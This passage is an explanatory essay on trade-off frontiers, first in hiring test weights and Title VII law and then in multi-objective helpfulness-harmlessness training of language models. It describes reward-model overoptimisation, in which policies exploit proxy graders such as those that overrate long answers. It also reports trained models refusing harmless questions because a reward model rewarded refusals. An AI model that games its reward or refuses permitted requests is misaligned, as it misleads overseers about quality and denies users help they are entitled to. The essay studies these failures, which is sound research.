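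More data would not have revealed the error, because a wrong multiplier distorts a study of 100,000 employees as much as a study of 100. More studies would only have made the wrong estimate of 0.51 look more precise. According to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), some practitioners did have a clue, because they had been frustrated for years that their own studies never produced validities as high as the published ones.

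The true frontier stayed where it was and researchers had misjudged its position, so this is strictly neither shrinkage nor shift. For an employer already using the old weights, though, the effect resembles shift, because weights that were best for one set of statistics have to work under another. Actual shift may have occurred too. Sackett and colleagues report that a later analysis by Griebe and colleagues, covering 113 studies from this century, puts the validity of cognitive ability at only 0.23. Griebe and colleagues suggest that manufacturing jobs dominated the older studies, while modern jobs depend more on teamwork.

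### What the revision did to the frontier

A calculation with two tests, cognitive ability and a structured interview, shows the effect. It uses the revised summary's group differences, 0.79 for cognitive ability and 0.23 for the interview, and the 2007 example's correlation of 0.24 between the two tests.

| | 1998 validities | 2022 validities | With cognitive ability at 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
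| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Best validity with both tests | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Composite d at that validity | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Validity lost by using the interview alone | 21% | 11% | 5% |

The highest achievable validity falls, but increasing diversity also sacrifices less validity. The most valid composite now relies less on the test with the largest group difference, so the frontier starts from a smaller d, and dropping that test reduces validity less.

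Sackett and colleagues found the same pattern with six types of test. Under the old figures, cognitive ability had the largest weight, 0.40, and leaving it out lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.46. Under the new figures, its weight is 0.23, lower than the weights for interviews, integrity tests and biodata, and leaving it out lowers validity from 0.61 to 0.56.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the mistake's effect on validity. If the correlations between the tests are about the same in both sets of data, the old weights have a validity of about 0.53 under the new figures, whereas an employer using them would have expected 0.66. Of the 0.13 shortfall, 0.05 arises because the tests are less valid than the old figures indicated and 0.08 because the weights are wrong. The employer would have done at least as well by dropping the cognitive test and weighting the other five properly.

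Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, compared combinations of the same six types of test. They conclude that leaving out cognitive tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. Reaching an adverse impact ratio of 0.80 still requires giving up some validity, though less than researchers used to think.

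Some earlier frontiers don't need redrawing. The 2007 example gave cognitive ability a validity of 0.32, close to the revised 0.31, whereas the 2008 analysis used 0.51. The drop from 0.51 to 0.31 is twice the difference in correlations that De Corte and colleagues counted as strong in their 2019 simulations. Weightings near the diverse end are still fairly safe from this error, because they put little or no weight on the cognitive test.

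### Objections to the revised figures

Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can matter in studies of current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only if the employer originally selected people using a measure that correlates above 0.70 with the new test and hired no more than about one applicant in ten. They consider it implausible that the average study meets both conditions.

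That reply is persuasive that the old correction was clearly too large for most studies, but it is weaker support for exactly 0.31. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody generally knows how strongly a new test correlates with whatever an employer used years earlier. If many employees in these studies had passed some other cognitive test, the true figure is higher. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for one, which they call "the principle of conservative estimation". Their estimates are therefore more likely to be slightly low than slightly high.

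A commentary, *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), stresses the difference between a testing method and the quality it measures. An interview is a method, and its questions can test reasoning, job knowledge or friendliness. Structured interviews therefore have no single validity or group difference of the kind a particular questionnaire might have. An employer who replaces a cognitive test with an interview full of reasoning problems may get much of the old group difference back.

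Cognitive tests may still be worth using for some jobs. Sackett and colleagues say these tests remain the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, though nobody has yet rechecked the validities for training in the same way.

Validity also varies widely between workplaces. Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, but the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. Biodata with empirically chosen scoring averages 0.38, but the low end of its range is 0.26, so a cautious employer might prefer it despite the lower average. Even if every published average is correct, the validities at an employer that bases its weights on them may differ.

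Estimates of group differences have also needed revision. Bobko and Roth (2013), in *Reviewing, Categorizing, and Analyzing the Literature on Black-White Mean Differences*, pointed out that they are subject to many of the same biases as validity estimates. For instance, if an employer has already screened people on ability, group differences will be smaller among its staff than among its applicants. An employer that based its weights on staff data would then expect more diversity among its hires than it would get.

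### When an alternative counts as less discriminatory

Under Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, an employer can defend a test with adverse impact by showing that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the employer's needs with less adverse impact and that the employer refused to adopt it. A different set of weights could be such an alternative, so the reliability of an estimated frontier can matter in court.

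In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black et al. (2024) argue that many different models can usually predict an outcome equally well, so when one has a disparate impact, another that performs as well almost always has less. Developers rarely find that model unless they look for it, so Black et al. want the law to require a search. They argue that it makes little sense to call a model necessary if a reasonable effort would have found a fairer one that is just as accurate.

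But searching is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Suppose a company tests 100 models that all have a true adverse impact ratio of 0.72, and each estimate has an independent error of about 0.04, as in a sample the size of Hickman's. The best-looking model will then show a ratio of about 0.82 on average and appear to pass the four-fifths rule. Real models make similar errors on the same applicants, so the effect would be smaller, but an alternative found this way still needs testing on applicants whose data weren't used in the search. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas similarly show that purely numerical definitions of such an algorithm have fundamental difficulties without held-out data, and argue that courts will have to ask what search and what evidence are reasonable.

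Employers also have to consider whether it is lawful to choose weights with group outcomes in mind, a question that Rupp and colleagues examined for Pareto-optimal weighting. Hickman and colleagues read the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* as permitting adjustments for fairness while an employer designs a test, but not during or after its use. On that reading, an employer should settle the weights before any applicant takes the tests.

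Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* lists two steps that came before the Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations, which cover organisations that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs can still propose a less discriminatory alternative under Title VII, but will have to find and test it with little help from federal agencies.

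## How helpfulness-harmlessness frontiers are produced

An employer can calculate the result of any set of test weights from a short table of validities, correlations and group differences, but a developer has no such formula for a language model. To learn how a given balance of helpfulness and harmlessness will turn out, the developer normally has to train a model on it, have the model answer a few thousand prompts, score the answers and average the scores. Each balance tested this way gives one point on a graph, and the best points form the estimated frontier.

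*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) trained assistants on both objectives and analysed how the two compete. As *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes, crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. For harmlessness, they wrote prompts likely to draw out harmful answers, which is known as red-teaming. Models trained on both sets of judgements were significantly more harmless than models trained on the helpfulness judgements alone. Later experiments still use the dataset of these judgements, HH-RLHF.

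The two objectives conflict strongly, at least in the reward models that stand in for them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, took answers from a model trained on neither objective and found that two reward models, one for each objective, put a pair of answers in the same order only 26% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

### The weighted reward and its solution

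Most methods start from the weighted sum of the two rewards and subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model:

average of [w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness] − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Bai and colleagues found that the gain in reward is roughly proportional to the square root of KL, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence.

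For a fixed prompt, this objective has an exact solution, which Lee and colleagues give for any number of rewards:

best probability of a response = starting probability × exp(weighted reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Take the request about the locked door from the first section, with the same invented scores, and suppose the starting model gives full instructions half the time, gives general advice 30% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, the formula gives these policies:

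| | Full instructions | General advice | Refusal | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| w = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| w = 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

The last three rows are points on a frontier. The policy at w = 0.5 scores better than the starting model on both objectives, while the other two gain on one objective and lose on the other. A higher β keeps every policy closer to the starting model. With β = 1, the probabilities at w = 0.5 would be 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19.

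Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes answers and the reward models score them. An answer's *advantage* is its actual score minus its expected score. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits the size of each update to the model.

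### Where the weights enter

The oldest approach, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), trains a separate model for every value of w. This optimises each point on the frontier directly but takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues needed 11 runs and 102 hours of GPU time to get 11 points from a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) cut this to one run per objective. The developer trains one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then averages their parameters:

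parameters(w) = w × parameters of the helpful model + (1 − w) × parameters of the harmless model

With two objectives, this took Lee and colleagues 18.5 GPU hours. The two models must have the same architecture and starting point. The intermediate models get no training of their own, so their quality depends on whether averaging the two models' parameters also gives a sensible average of their behaviour.

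Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids reinforcement learning. It turns the solution formula around, so that β times the log of (policy probability / starting probability) acts as the reward, and it adjusts the policy until the preferred answer in each pair has the higher implied reward. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) extended this to several objectives under the name MODPO. With two objectives, the implied reward has to equal the weighted sum, so fitting it to helpfulness judgements requires subtracting the harmlessness part first:

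helpfulness gap = [β × gap in log ratios − (1 − w) × harmlessness gap] / w

The subtracted term is the *margin*. In the example, full instructions score 0.3 higher than general advice on helpfulness and 0.5 lower on harmlessness. At w = 0.5, β times the gap in log ratios must therefore be 0.15 − 0.25, or −0.10. The policy shifts towards general advice even though full instructions were judged more helpful. MODPO is equivalent in theory to MORLHF and takes less compute in practice, but each w still needs its own training run.

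*Safe RLHF* (2023) replaced the fixed weight with a limit on harm. A cost model scores harmfulness, and as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, the policy maximises average helpfulness on condition that average cost stays below a threshold d. In training this becomes

helpfulness − λ × (cost − d)

where the multiplier λ changes as training goes on. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also handle images, gives the update rule:

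ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α × λ (old) × excess cost

Here α is a learning rate, and the excess cost comes from a moving average of the cost model's scores. λ rises when answers are too harmful on average and falls when they are within the limit. Since the program divides everything by 1 + λ, harmlessness has an effective weight of λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.2 at λ = 0.25. The developer chooses the limit and training determines the weight, much as De Corte's 1999 method found the best-performing hires at a chosen adverse impact ratio. Repeating the training with different limits traces a frontier.

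In an early test reported with the dataset *BeaverTails* (2023), training the model Alpaca-7B in this way lowered the cost scores that a fixed cost model gave its responses to red-team prompts. However, an estimated average cost can fall below the limit by luck, a problem hiring researchers would recognise. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2025 successor, HC-RLHF, that requires the limit to hold with high confidence.

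The remaining family of methods trains a single policy that takes the objective weights as input. Rewards-in-Context (2024) writes target scores into the prompt and trains on examples labelled with their scores. Panacea (2024) builds the objective weights into the model's layers. MO-ODPO (2025) writes them into the prompt as text. A user can then ask for any balance without further training, but the developer has to decide which objective weights to use in training.

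### Gradients instead of fixed weights

Two methods from 2025 let the weights on the objectives change at every training step. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, start from an older technique, multiple-gradient descent. Each objective has a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that objective fastest. The technique looks for the shortest mixture of the gradients:

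minimise the length of a × g₁ + (1 − a) × g₂, with a between 0 and 1

If the shortest mixture is nonzero, a small step along it improves both objectives. Otherwise, no small step can improve both, and the model is *Pareto-stationary*. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but a stationary model may still be far from the true frontier.

Multiple-gradient descent improves all objectives at the same rate, which is inefficient when one is nearly finished. GAPO, the method of Li and colleagues, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest mixture. Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 2, the harmlessness gradient has length 1, and the two are at right angles. Multiple-gradient descent gives helpfulness a share of 0.2, and both objectives rise equally fast. GAPO with p = 1 gives helpfulness a share of 0.5, and it rises twice as fast as harmlessness.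 With p = 2, it rises four times as fast. To save memory, Li and colleagues compute the gradients only for the model's last layer.

Mistral-7B was trained with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF* on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 preference judgements. The table gives average scores on about 8,200 test prompts from the same dataset. Harmlessness is the cost score with its sign reversed.

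| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

Both versions of GAPO beat multiple-gradient descent and Safe RLHF on both objectives. The comparison with Safe RLHF is weaker evidence than it seems, because the starting model already met the limit on average. Li and colleagues suspect that λ therefore fell quickly and training put little weight on harmlessness. A stricter limit would have produced a different point, and one point per method is not enough to tell which has the better frontier.

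Their other method, P-GAPO, does draw a frontier. It scales each gradient to length 1 and adds them with the user's weights:

new parameters = old parameters + η × (w × g₁/‖g₁‖ + (1 − w) × g₂/‖g₂‖)

where η is the learning rate. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on helpfulness, P-GAPO mostly did better than MORLHF, while at 0.2 and 0.8 MORLHF was slightly ahead. Both frontiers lay entirely outside that of rewarded soups, so averaging parameters saved computing time at a visible loss of quality.

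Gradients of a model with billions of parameters are expensive to compare. PAMA, which He and Maghsudi (2025) introduced in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, compares advantages instead, and each of those is a single number. It first sets negative advantages to zero, so training never directly pushes down a bad answer. It then minimises

(c₁ × A₁ + c₂ × A₂)², with c₁ + c₂ = 1 and neither below zero

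The weights can be calculated without a search. If the advantages are 0.8 and 0.3, the objective with 0.3 gets all the weight. If either advantage is zero, the combined step is zero. The amount of computation grows with the number of objectives but doesn't depend on the size of the model. He and Maghsudi prove that training converges to a Pareto-stationary point, under assumptions about smoothness and step size.

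Their experiments never pair harmlessness with helpfulness. The second objective is always length, which they reward directly. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, PAMA had the best scores on both positive sentiment (2.32, against 1.62 for MORLHF) and length (1.42 against 1.23). With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, trained on HH-RLHF prompts, the three methods gave three different trade-offs:

| Method | Harmlessness | Length reward | Approximate characters |
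|---|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 | 440 |
| MORLHF | −0.13 | 5.35 | 750 |
| Multiple-gradient descent (approximate) | −0.28 | 9.08 | 1,270 |

No method here beats another on both objectives, though He and Maghsudi present this result as a success in balancing them. PAMA's answers are the least harmful, but they are also the shortest. Short answers have less room for harmful content, and the result provides little evidence about helpfulness.

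### Hypervolume

Researchers often compare whole frontiers by *hypervolume*. With two objectives this is the area between the frontier and a reference point that is worse than every result. The three policies for the locked door had helpfulness and harmlessness of (0.34, 0.89), (0.66, 0.64) and (0.86, 0.37). With the reference point at (0, 0), the area splits into three rectangles:

0.34 × 0.89 + (0.66 − 0.34) × 0.64 + (0.86 − 0.66) × 0.37 = 0.58

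A rival method that offers only one policy, at (0.70, 0.70), has a hypervolume of 0.49, which is lower than that of the three policies. Moving the reference point to (0.3, 0.3) reverses the ranking, with 0.15 for the three policies and 0.16 for the rival. Lee and colleagues place their reference point slightly below the worst score that any compared method gets on each objective, so adding a worse method changes every hypervolume, and figures from different papers are not comparable. Noise also tends to inflate the hypervolume, since a point that scores too high by chance pushes the boundary outwards, while one that scores too low can be dominated by its neighbours, which limits the loss of area.

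### Practising on the weights a model serves worst

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, trains one policy on weights written into the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Earlier methods of this kind drew the weights used in training from a fixed distribution, but no fixed distribution worked well for every pair of objectives. Of three tested on HH-RLHF, the one concentrated on balanced weights performed best for harmlessness against helpfulness and worst for humour against helpfulness. In MAESTRO, an adversary chooses the distribution during training.

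The distribution is a Dirichlet distribution, which for two objectives has two settings, α₁ and α₂. If both are 1, all weights are equally likely. Values above 1 favour balanced weights, and values below 1 favour extreme ones. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 8 prompts and a set of weights for each from the current distribution, and let the model answer.
2. Convert each reward to something close to its rank among the 8 answers, so that an objective with larger numbers does not dominate. Combine these with the weights into a total R for each answer.
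3. Move the distribution towards weights with low totals.
4. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and update the policy by PPO on the ordinary weighted reward.

The third step uses this rule for each setting i:

αᵢ (new) = αᵢ (old) × exp(−η × gᵢ)

gᵢ = average of (R − average R) × (ln wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(α₁ + α₂))

The second bracket, in which ψ is the digamma function, measures how much more likely the given weights would become if αᵢ rose. If raising αᵢ would produce more weights on which the model already does well, gᵢ is positive and the rule lowers αᵢ. With η = 0.1, both settings at 1, g₁ = 0.5 and g₂ = −0.5, the new settings are 0.95 and 1.05, and the average weight on the first objective drops from 0.50 to 0.475. Lee and colleagues call the use of ranks a heuristic because it no longer follows the exact gradient of their objective.

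LLaMA-2-7B was trained on three datasets. The table gives results for the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, averaged over five random seeds. The third column is the weighted reward at the weights where the method performs worst.

| Method | Hypervolume | Reward at worst-served weights | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
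| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Bone Soups (2025) is a variant of rewarded soups that averages models trained on skewed mixtures of the rewards. MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups is several times the variation between random seeds. These numbers do not include MORLHF, but in the plotted frontiers MAESTRO matches or exceeds MORLHF and takes less than a tenth as long to train.

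MAESTRO's lead nearly disappears on a summarisation task, where the objectives are to state a post's main point and to add nothing false. Its hypervolume is 1.48, compared with 1.47 for Bone Soups. The two reward models for this task rank answers almost independently, so there is little trade-off between the objectives. Lee and colleagues also had to rebuild Panacea and ran Bone Soups without one of its steps, which may have disadvantaged both methods.

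### Points that a weighted sum cannot reach

A weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal choices however finely the developer varies w. Suppose the general advice about the locked door scored only 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.60 for harmlessness. It would still be Pareto-optimal among the three responses, since full instructions (0.9 and 0.3) are less harmless and refusal (0.1 and 1.0) is less helpful. But no w would select it. It comes closest at w = 0.47, where the other two both score 0.58 and the advice scores 0.53. On a graph, the advice lies below the straight line between the other two. A frontier that dips inward like this is called *non-convex*.

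A policy could also refuse 56% of the time and give full instructions otherwise. Its averages would be 0.45 and 0.69, at least as good as the advice on both objectives. If a developer can mix policies like this, the set of achievable averages is convex, and a weighted sum can find every Pareto-optimal trade-off. Lee and colleagues note that this is an idealisation for any single model. Mixing may also be undesirable, because a tenant who asks for help probably prefers reliable advice to a random choice between instructions and a refusal. The averages do not show this difference.

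Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, add that a weighted sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a severe failure on another. They recommend firm limits for harms that should not be traded for gains elsewhere. Enforcing a limit with an adjustable multiplier, λ, still misses points in the frontier's dent. If the limit requires a harmlessness of at least 0.60, full instructions score highest at a low λ and refusal scores highest at a high λ, but the advice does not score highest at any λ. Normal-boundary intersection, the technique from the hiring research, can find such points because it moves outwards from a line instead of maximising a sum.

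Evolutionary search can also produce these frontiers. In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) kept a population of 32 small add-ons to Mistral-7B and scored each on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Over 50 generations they randomly altered and combined the add-ons, preferring those that no other beat on all objectives. They also kept an archive of good add-ons from each region of the graph. The final hypervolume was 0.84, against 0.80 and 0.82 for two other evolutionary methods, and 23% of the archive had combinations of scores that no gradient-based run reached. But this doesn't show that the extra points lie in a dent in the frontier, because the gradient-based methods each produced a single model rather than a frontier.

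### Which prompts and which graders

| Experiment | Training prompts | Training graders | Evaluation prompts | Evaluation graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | PKU-SafeRLHF | Reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF* | Test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF; 212 others | Same two models; GPT-4o for the 212 |
| P-GAPO | PKU-SafeRLHF | Same as GAPO | Test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF | Same as in training |
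| PAMA (7B) | HH-RLHF | A harmlessness reward model and a length formula | Test prompts from HH-RLHF | Same as in training |
| MAESTRO | HH-RLHF, BeaverTails, Reddit posts | One reward model per objective | Test prompts from the same datasets | Same as in training; other reward models in an extra check |
| EvoPref | HH-RLHF | A helpfulness reward model, Llama Guard 3, 100 TruthfulQA questions | Benchmarks, including 500 adversarial prompts | Llama Guard 3 for safety; other measures elsewhere |

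The main frontiers of P-GAPO and MAESTRO are therefore measured on new prompts but with the same graders used in training. The new prompts reveal any shrinkage caused by overfitting to the training prompts. But if a reward model overrates long answers, training makes answers longer, and the same reward model then gives them higher scores on new prompts too. The whole estimated frontier can move outwards without the answers getting any better. Rottman and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested their hiring model on new applicants with ratings from the same supervisors, but a language model can adapt to a grader's errors far more freely than a scoring formula can.

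Choosing a point from the published graph again selects partly for luck with the prompts. In the earlier example of ten equally good versions, the winner's score was about 0.03 too high on 200 prompts. The same calculation gives less than 0.01 on the 3,000 BeaverTails test prompts, so luck with prompts is a minor concern for MAESTRO. It matters more for EvoPref, which scored 1,600 add-ons on batches of only 256 prompts. If an add-on gives safe answers 90% of the time, its estimate from one batch has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the search favours add-ons whose errors are positive. Guo and colleagues tested their safest add-on on new adversarial prompts and found 93.8% safe answers, against 89.7% for the gradient-based method ORPO. That test removes the luck with prompts, but it scored answers with Llama Guard 3, which had also guided the search.

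## Language-model frontiers under new graders and new prompts

A language model's estimated frontier depends on the prompts and graders as well as the policies. A developer can keep the policies fixed, change either the prompts or the graders, and see which points are still Pareto-optimal.

### A new grader for the locked door

The three policies for the request about the locked door were trained at w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with a harmlessness grader that gave a refusal 1.0. Suppose a new grader gives the other two responses the same scores but gives a refusal only 0.4, perhaps because the people who judged its training data thought that leaving a tenant on the street also does harm.

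| Policy | Full instructions | General advice | Refusal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness, training grader | Harmlessness, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| w = 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The policies still give the same answers, but under the new grader the one at w = 0.2 is no longer Pareto-optimal. It refuses more than half the time, so its harmlessness score drops by 0.32, and the policy at w = 0.5 beats it on both objectives. The policy at w = 0.8 almost never refuses, so its scores hardly change. If the developer retrained at w = 0.2 with the new grader, the policy would give general advice 94% of the time and score 0.61 on helpfulness and 0.77 on harmlessness.

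Whether the loss is shrinkage or shift depends on why the graders differ. If both graders learned from random samples of the same people's judgements, and the training grader overrated refusals by chance, the loss is shrinkage, and more judgements would have reduced it. If the graders learned from people with different standards, the loss is shift. The training grader may also have a systematic error, like the one in the hiring validities that researchers revised in 2022. In that case the true frontier did not move, but more data of the same kind would not have reduced the loss.

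### Models that stop being Pareto-optimal

A researcher can isolate shrinkage by changing only the sample. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) did this in *Mind the Gap*, using two small prediction models and a standard dataset of loan applicants. The objectives were precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags). They split the data randomly, trained the models on 60%, picked the Pareto-optimal settings on another 20% and tested those settings on the last 20%.

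On the test data, some of the chosen models beat others on both objectives. The usual hypervolume doesn't reflect this, because a beaten model adds no area. Feurer and colleagues therefore calculate two versions. The optimistic version drops every model that is beaten by another on the test data, though a user choosing in advance couldn't know which ones to avoid. The pessimistic version keeps only the models that don't beat any other.

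| Model | Settings tried | Hypervolume when choosing | Optimistic, test data | Pessimistic, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| Random forest | 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| Random forest | 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| Linear model | 50 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.597 |
| Linear model | 200 | 0.633 | 0.599 | 0.586 |
| Linear model | 500 | 0.634 | 0.592 | 0.564 |

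For the linear model, trying ten times as many settings made the frontier look better but made both test results slightly worse. For the random forest, the longer search did find better models, but a user who picked badly from the final list would have gained almost nothing. These figures are noisy because they come from one small dataset.

In the locked-door case, the three policies had a hypervolume of 0.58 with the training grader. With the new grader, the optimistic hypervolume was 0.46 and the pessimistic one was 0.38. Comparisons of alignment methods generally report the optimistic one. A user who asks for "80% harmless" may get a beaten point. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, many weights produced beaten points even with the training graders.

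### Held-out graders

Lee and colleagues also rescored the answers that each method had already produced, using reward models that no method had used in training, one for each objective.

MAESTRO, their own method, still had the outermost frontier on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Rewards-in-Context, which writes target scores into the prompt, fell well inside the frontiers of the reinforcement-learning methods. Lee and colleagues say this is because it learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models and so depends on them most. On BeaverTails it already had the lowest hypervolume of the methods they tabulated, so its rank can hardly have changed, but it fell much further behind. They plot the rescored frontiers without giving hypervolumes, so the test supports MAESTRO's lead but doesn't show how much of it remained.

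The HH-RLHF results also revealed a fault in the harmlessness reward model used in training. When the weights favoured harmlessness, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. That reward model rewarded these refusals, but the held-out one penalised them. The half of every method's frontier that favoured harmlessness therefore got worse on both objectives, as the policy at w = 0.2 did in the toy case.

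This looks like a systematic error. Refusing was probably the better response to most of the red-teaming prompts behind HH-RLHF's harmlessness judgements, so the reward model had little chance to learn when refusing is wrong, and more prompts of the same kind would not help.

Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. That is reasonable for ranking the methods, but most people who use an assistant ask harmless questions, so the HH-RLHF result may better reflect what they would experience.

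Changing a grader before training can remove the trade-off. In the summarisation task, Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality and retrained. MAESTRO then gave nearly identical answers at every weight, and even MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each weight, produced only a slight spread. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the two reward models ranking answers almost independently. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original pair produced a range of trade-offs even though it agreed about as often (on 43.6% of comparisons, against 43.8% for the new pair).

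Changing the objectives did less damage. A MAESTRO policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could balance humour against helpfulness when only the instruction in its prompt changed. It covered four to five times the range of the untuned starting model under the same instructions. So at least part of what it had learned was to follow stated weights, whichever objectives they referred to.

### More optimisation against the same grader

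A developer can also keep both graders and train harder. In the formula for the best policy, this means lowering β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows the locked-door policy's average weighted score at w = 0.2, with harmlessness measured by each grader separately.

| β | Weighted score, training grader | Weighted score, new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.51 |
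| 1 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

The training score rises throughout. The new grader's score rises at first because general advice becomes more common, but overoptimisation then brings it below its starting value as refusals replace the advice. At w = 0.8, the same reduction in β raises the new grader's score from 0.61 to 0.78 without a later fall, because the policy moves towards full instructions, which both graders score alike. An error in one reward model can therefore make one end of a frontier fail under a new grader without affecting the other end.

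In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, optimised policies against those, and scored the results with the gold model. Its score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL (the divergence from the starting model), the gain after reinforcement learning followed

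gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Bai and colleagues' finding that reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of KL corresponds to the term with a. The term with b is the overoptimisation.

The gold model never changes in this experiment, so the experiment involves no shift. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), note that Gao's team found less overoptimisation with larger reward models and with more training data. In Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), estimation error comes from overfitting the preference data, and approximation error arises when a reward model cannot represent the preferences. More data reduces estimation error, which hiring researchers would call shrinkage. Larger models address approximation error, which would remain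 even with unlimited data.

Machine-learning researchers often blame "distribution shift" here, meaning that training moves the policy's answers away from those the reward model learned from. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) cites both this shift and uncertainty about the reward as causes. Users and their preferences stay the same, so the true frontier doesn't move. The experiment also leaves out a loss that can occur in real training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labels can differ from what people want, for example when someone picks an answer that only appears to match their intent.

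Moskovitz and colleagues extended this research to several rewards at once in 2023. They found that when rewards are combined in a weighted sum, the point beyond which raising each one lowers real quality depends on how the rewards correlate. If two reward models both favour long answers, for example, training on either one also raises the other and may push it past that point. A developer who finds a safe limit for each reward separately can therefore still exceed one of those limits when training on both.

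Their remedy was to train each reward only up to its limit, with multipliers that adjust during training as in *Safe RLHF*. Their multipliers range from −1 to 1, and a negative one lowers a score that has gone too far. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model and describes how to find the limit. The developer trains policies without a KL penalty, plots their scores against a gold model, repeats this several times and takes the most conservative turning point. This requires a trustworthy gold model, and a developer who had one would have less need of the limits.

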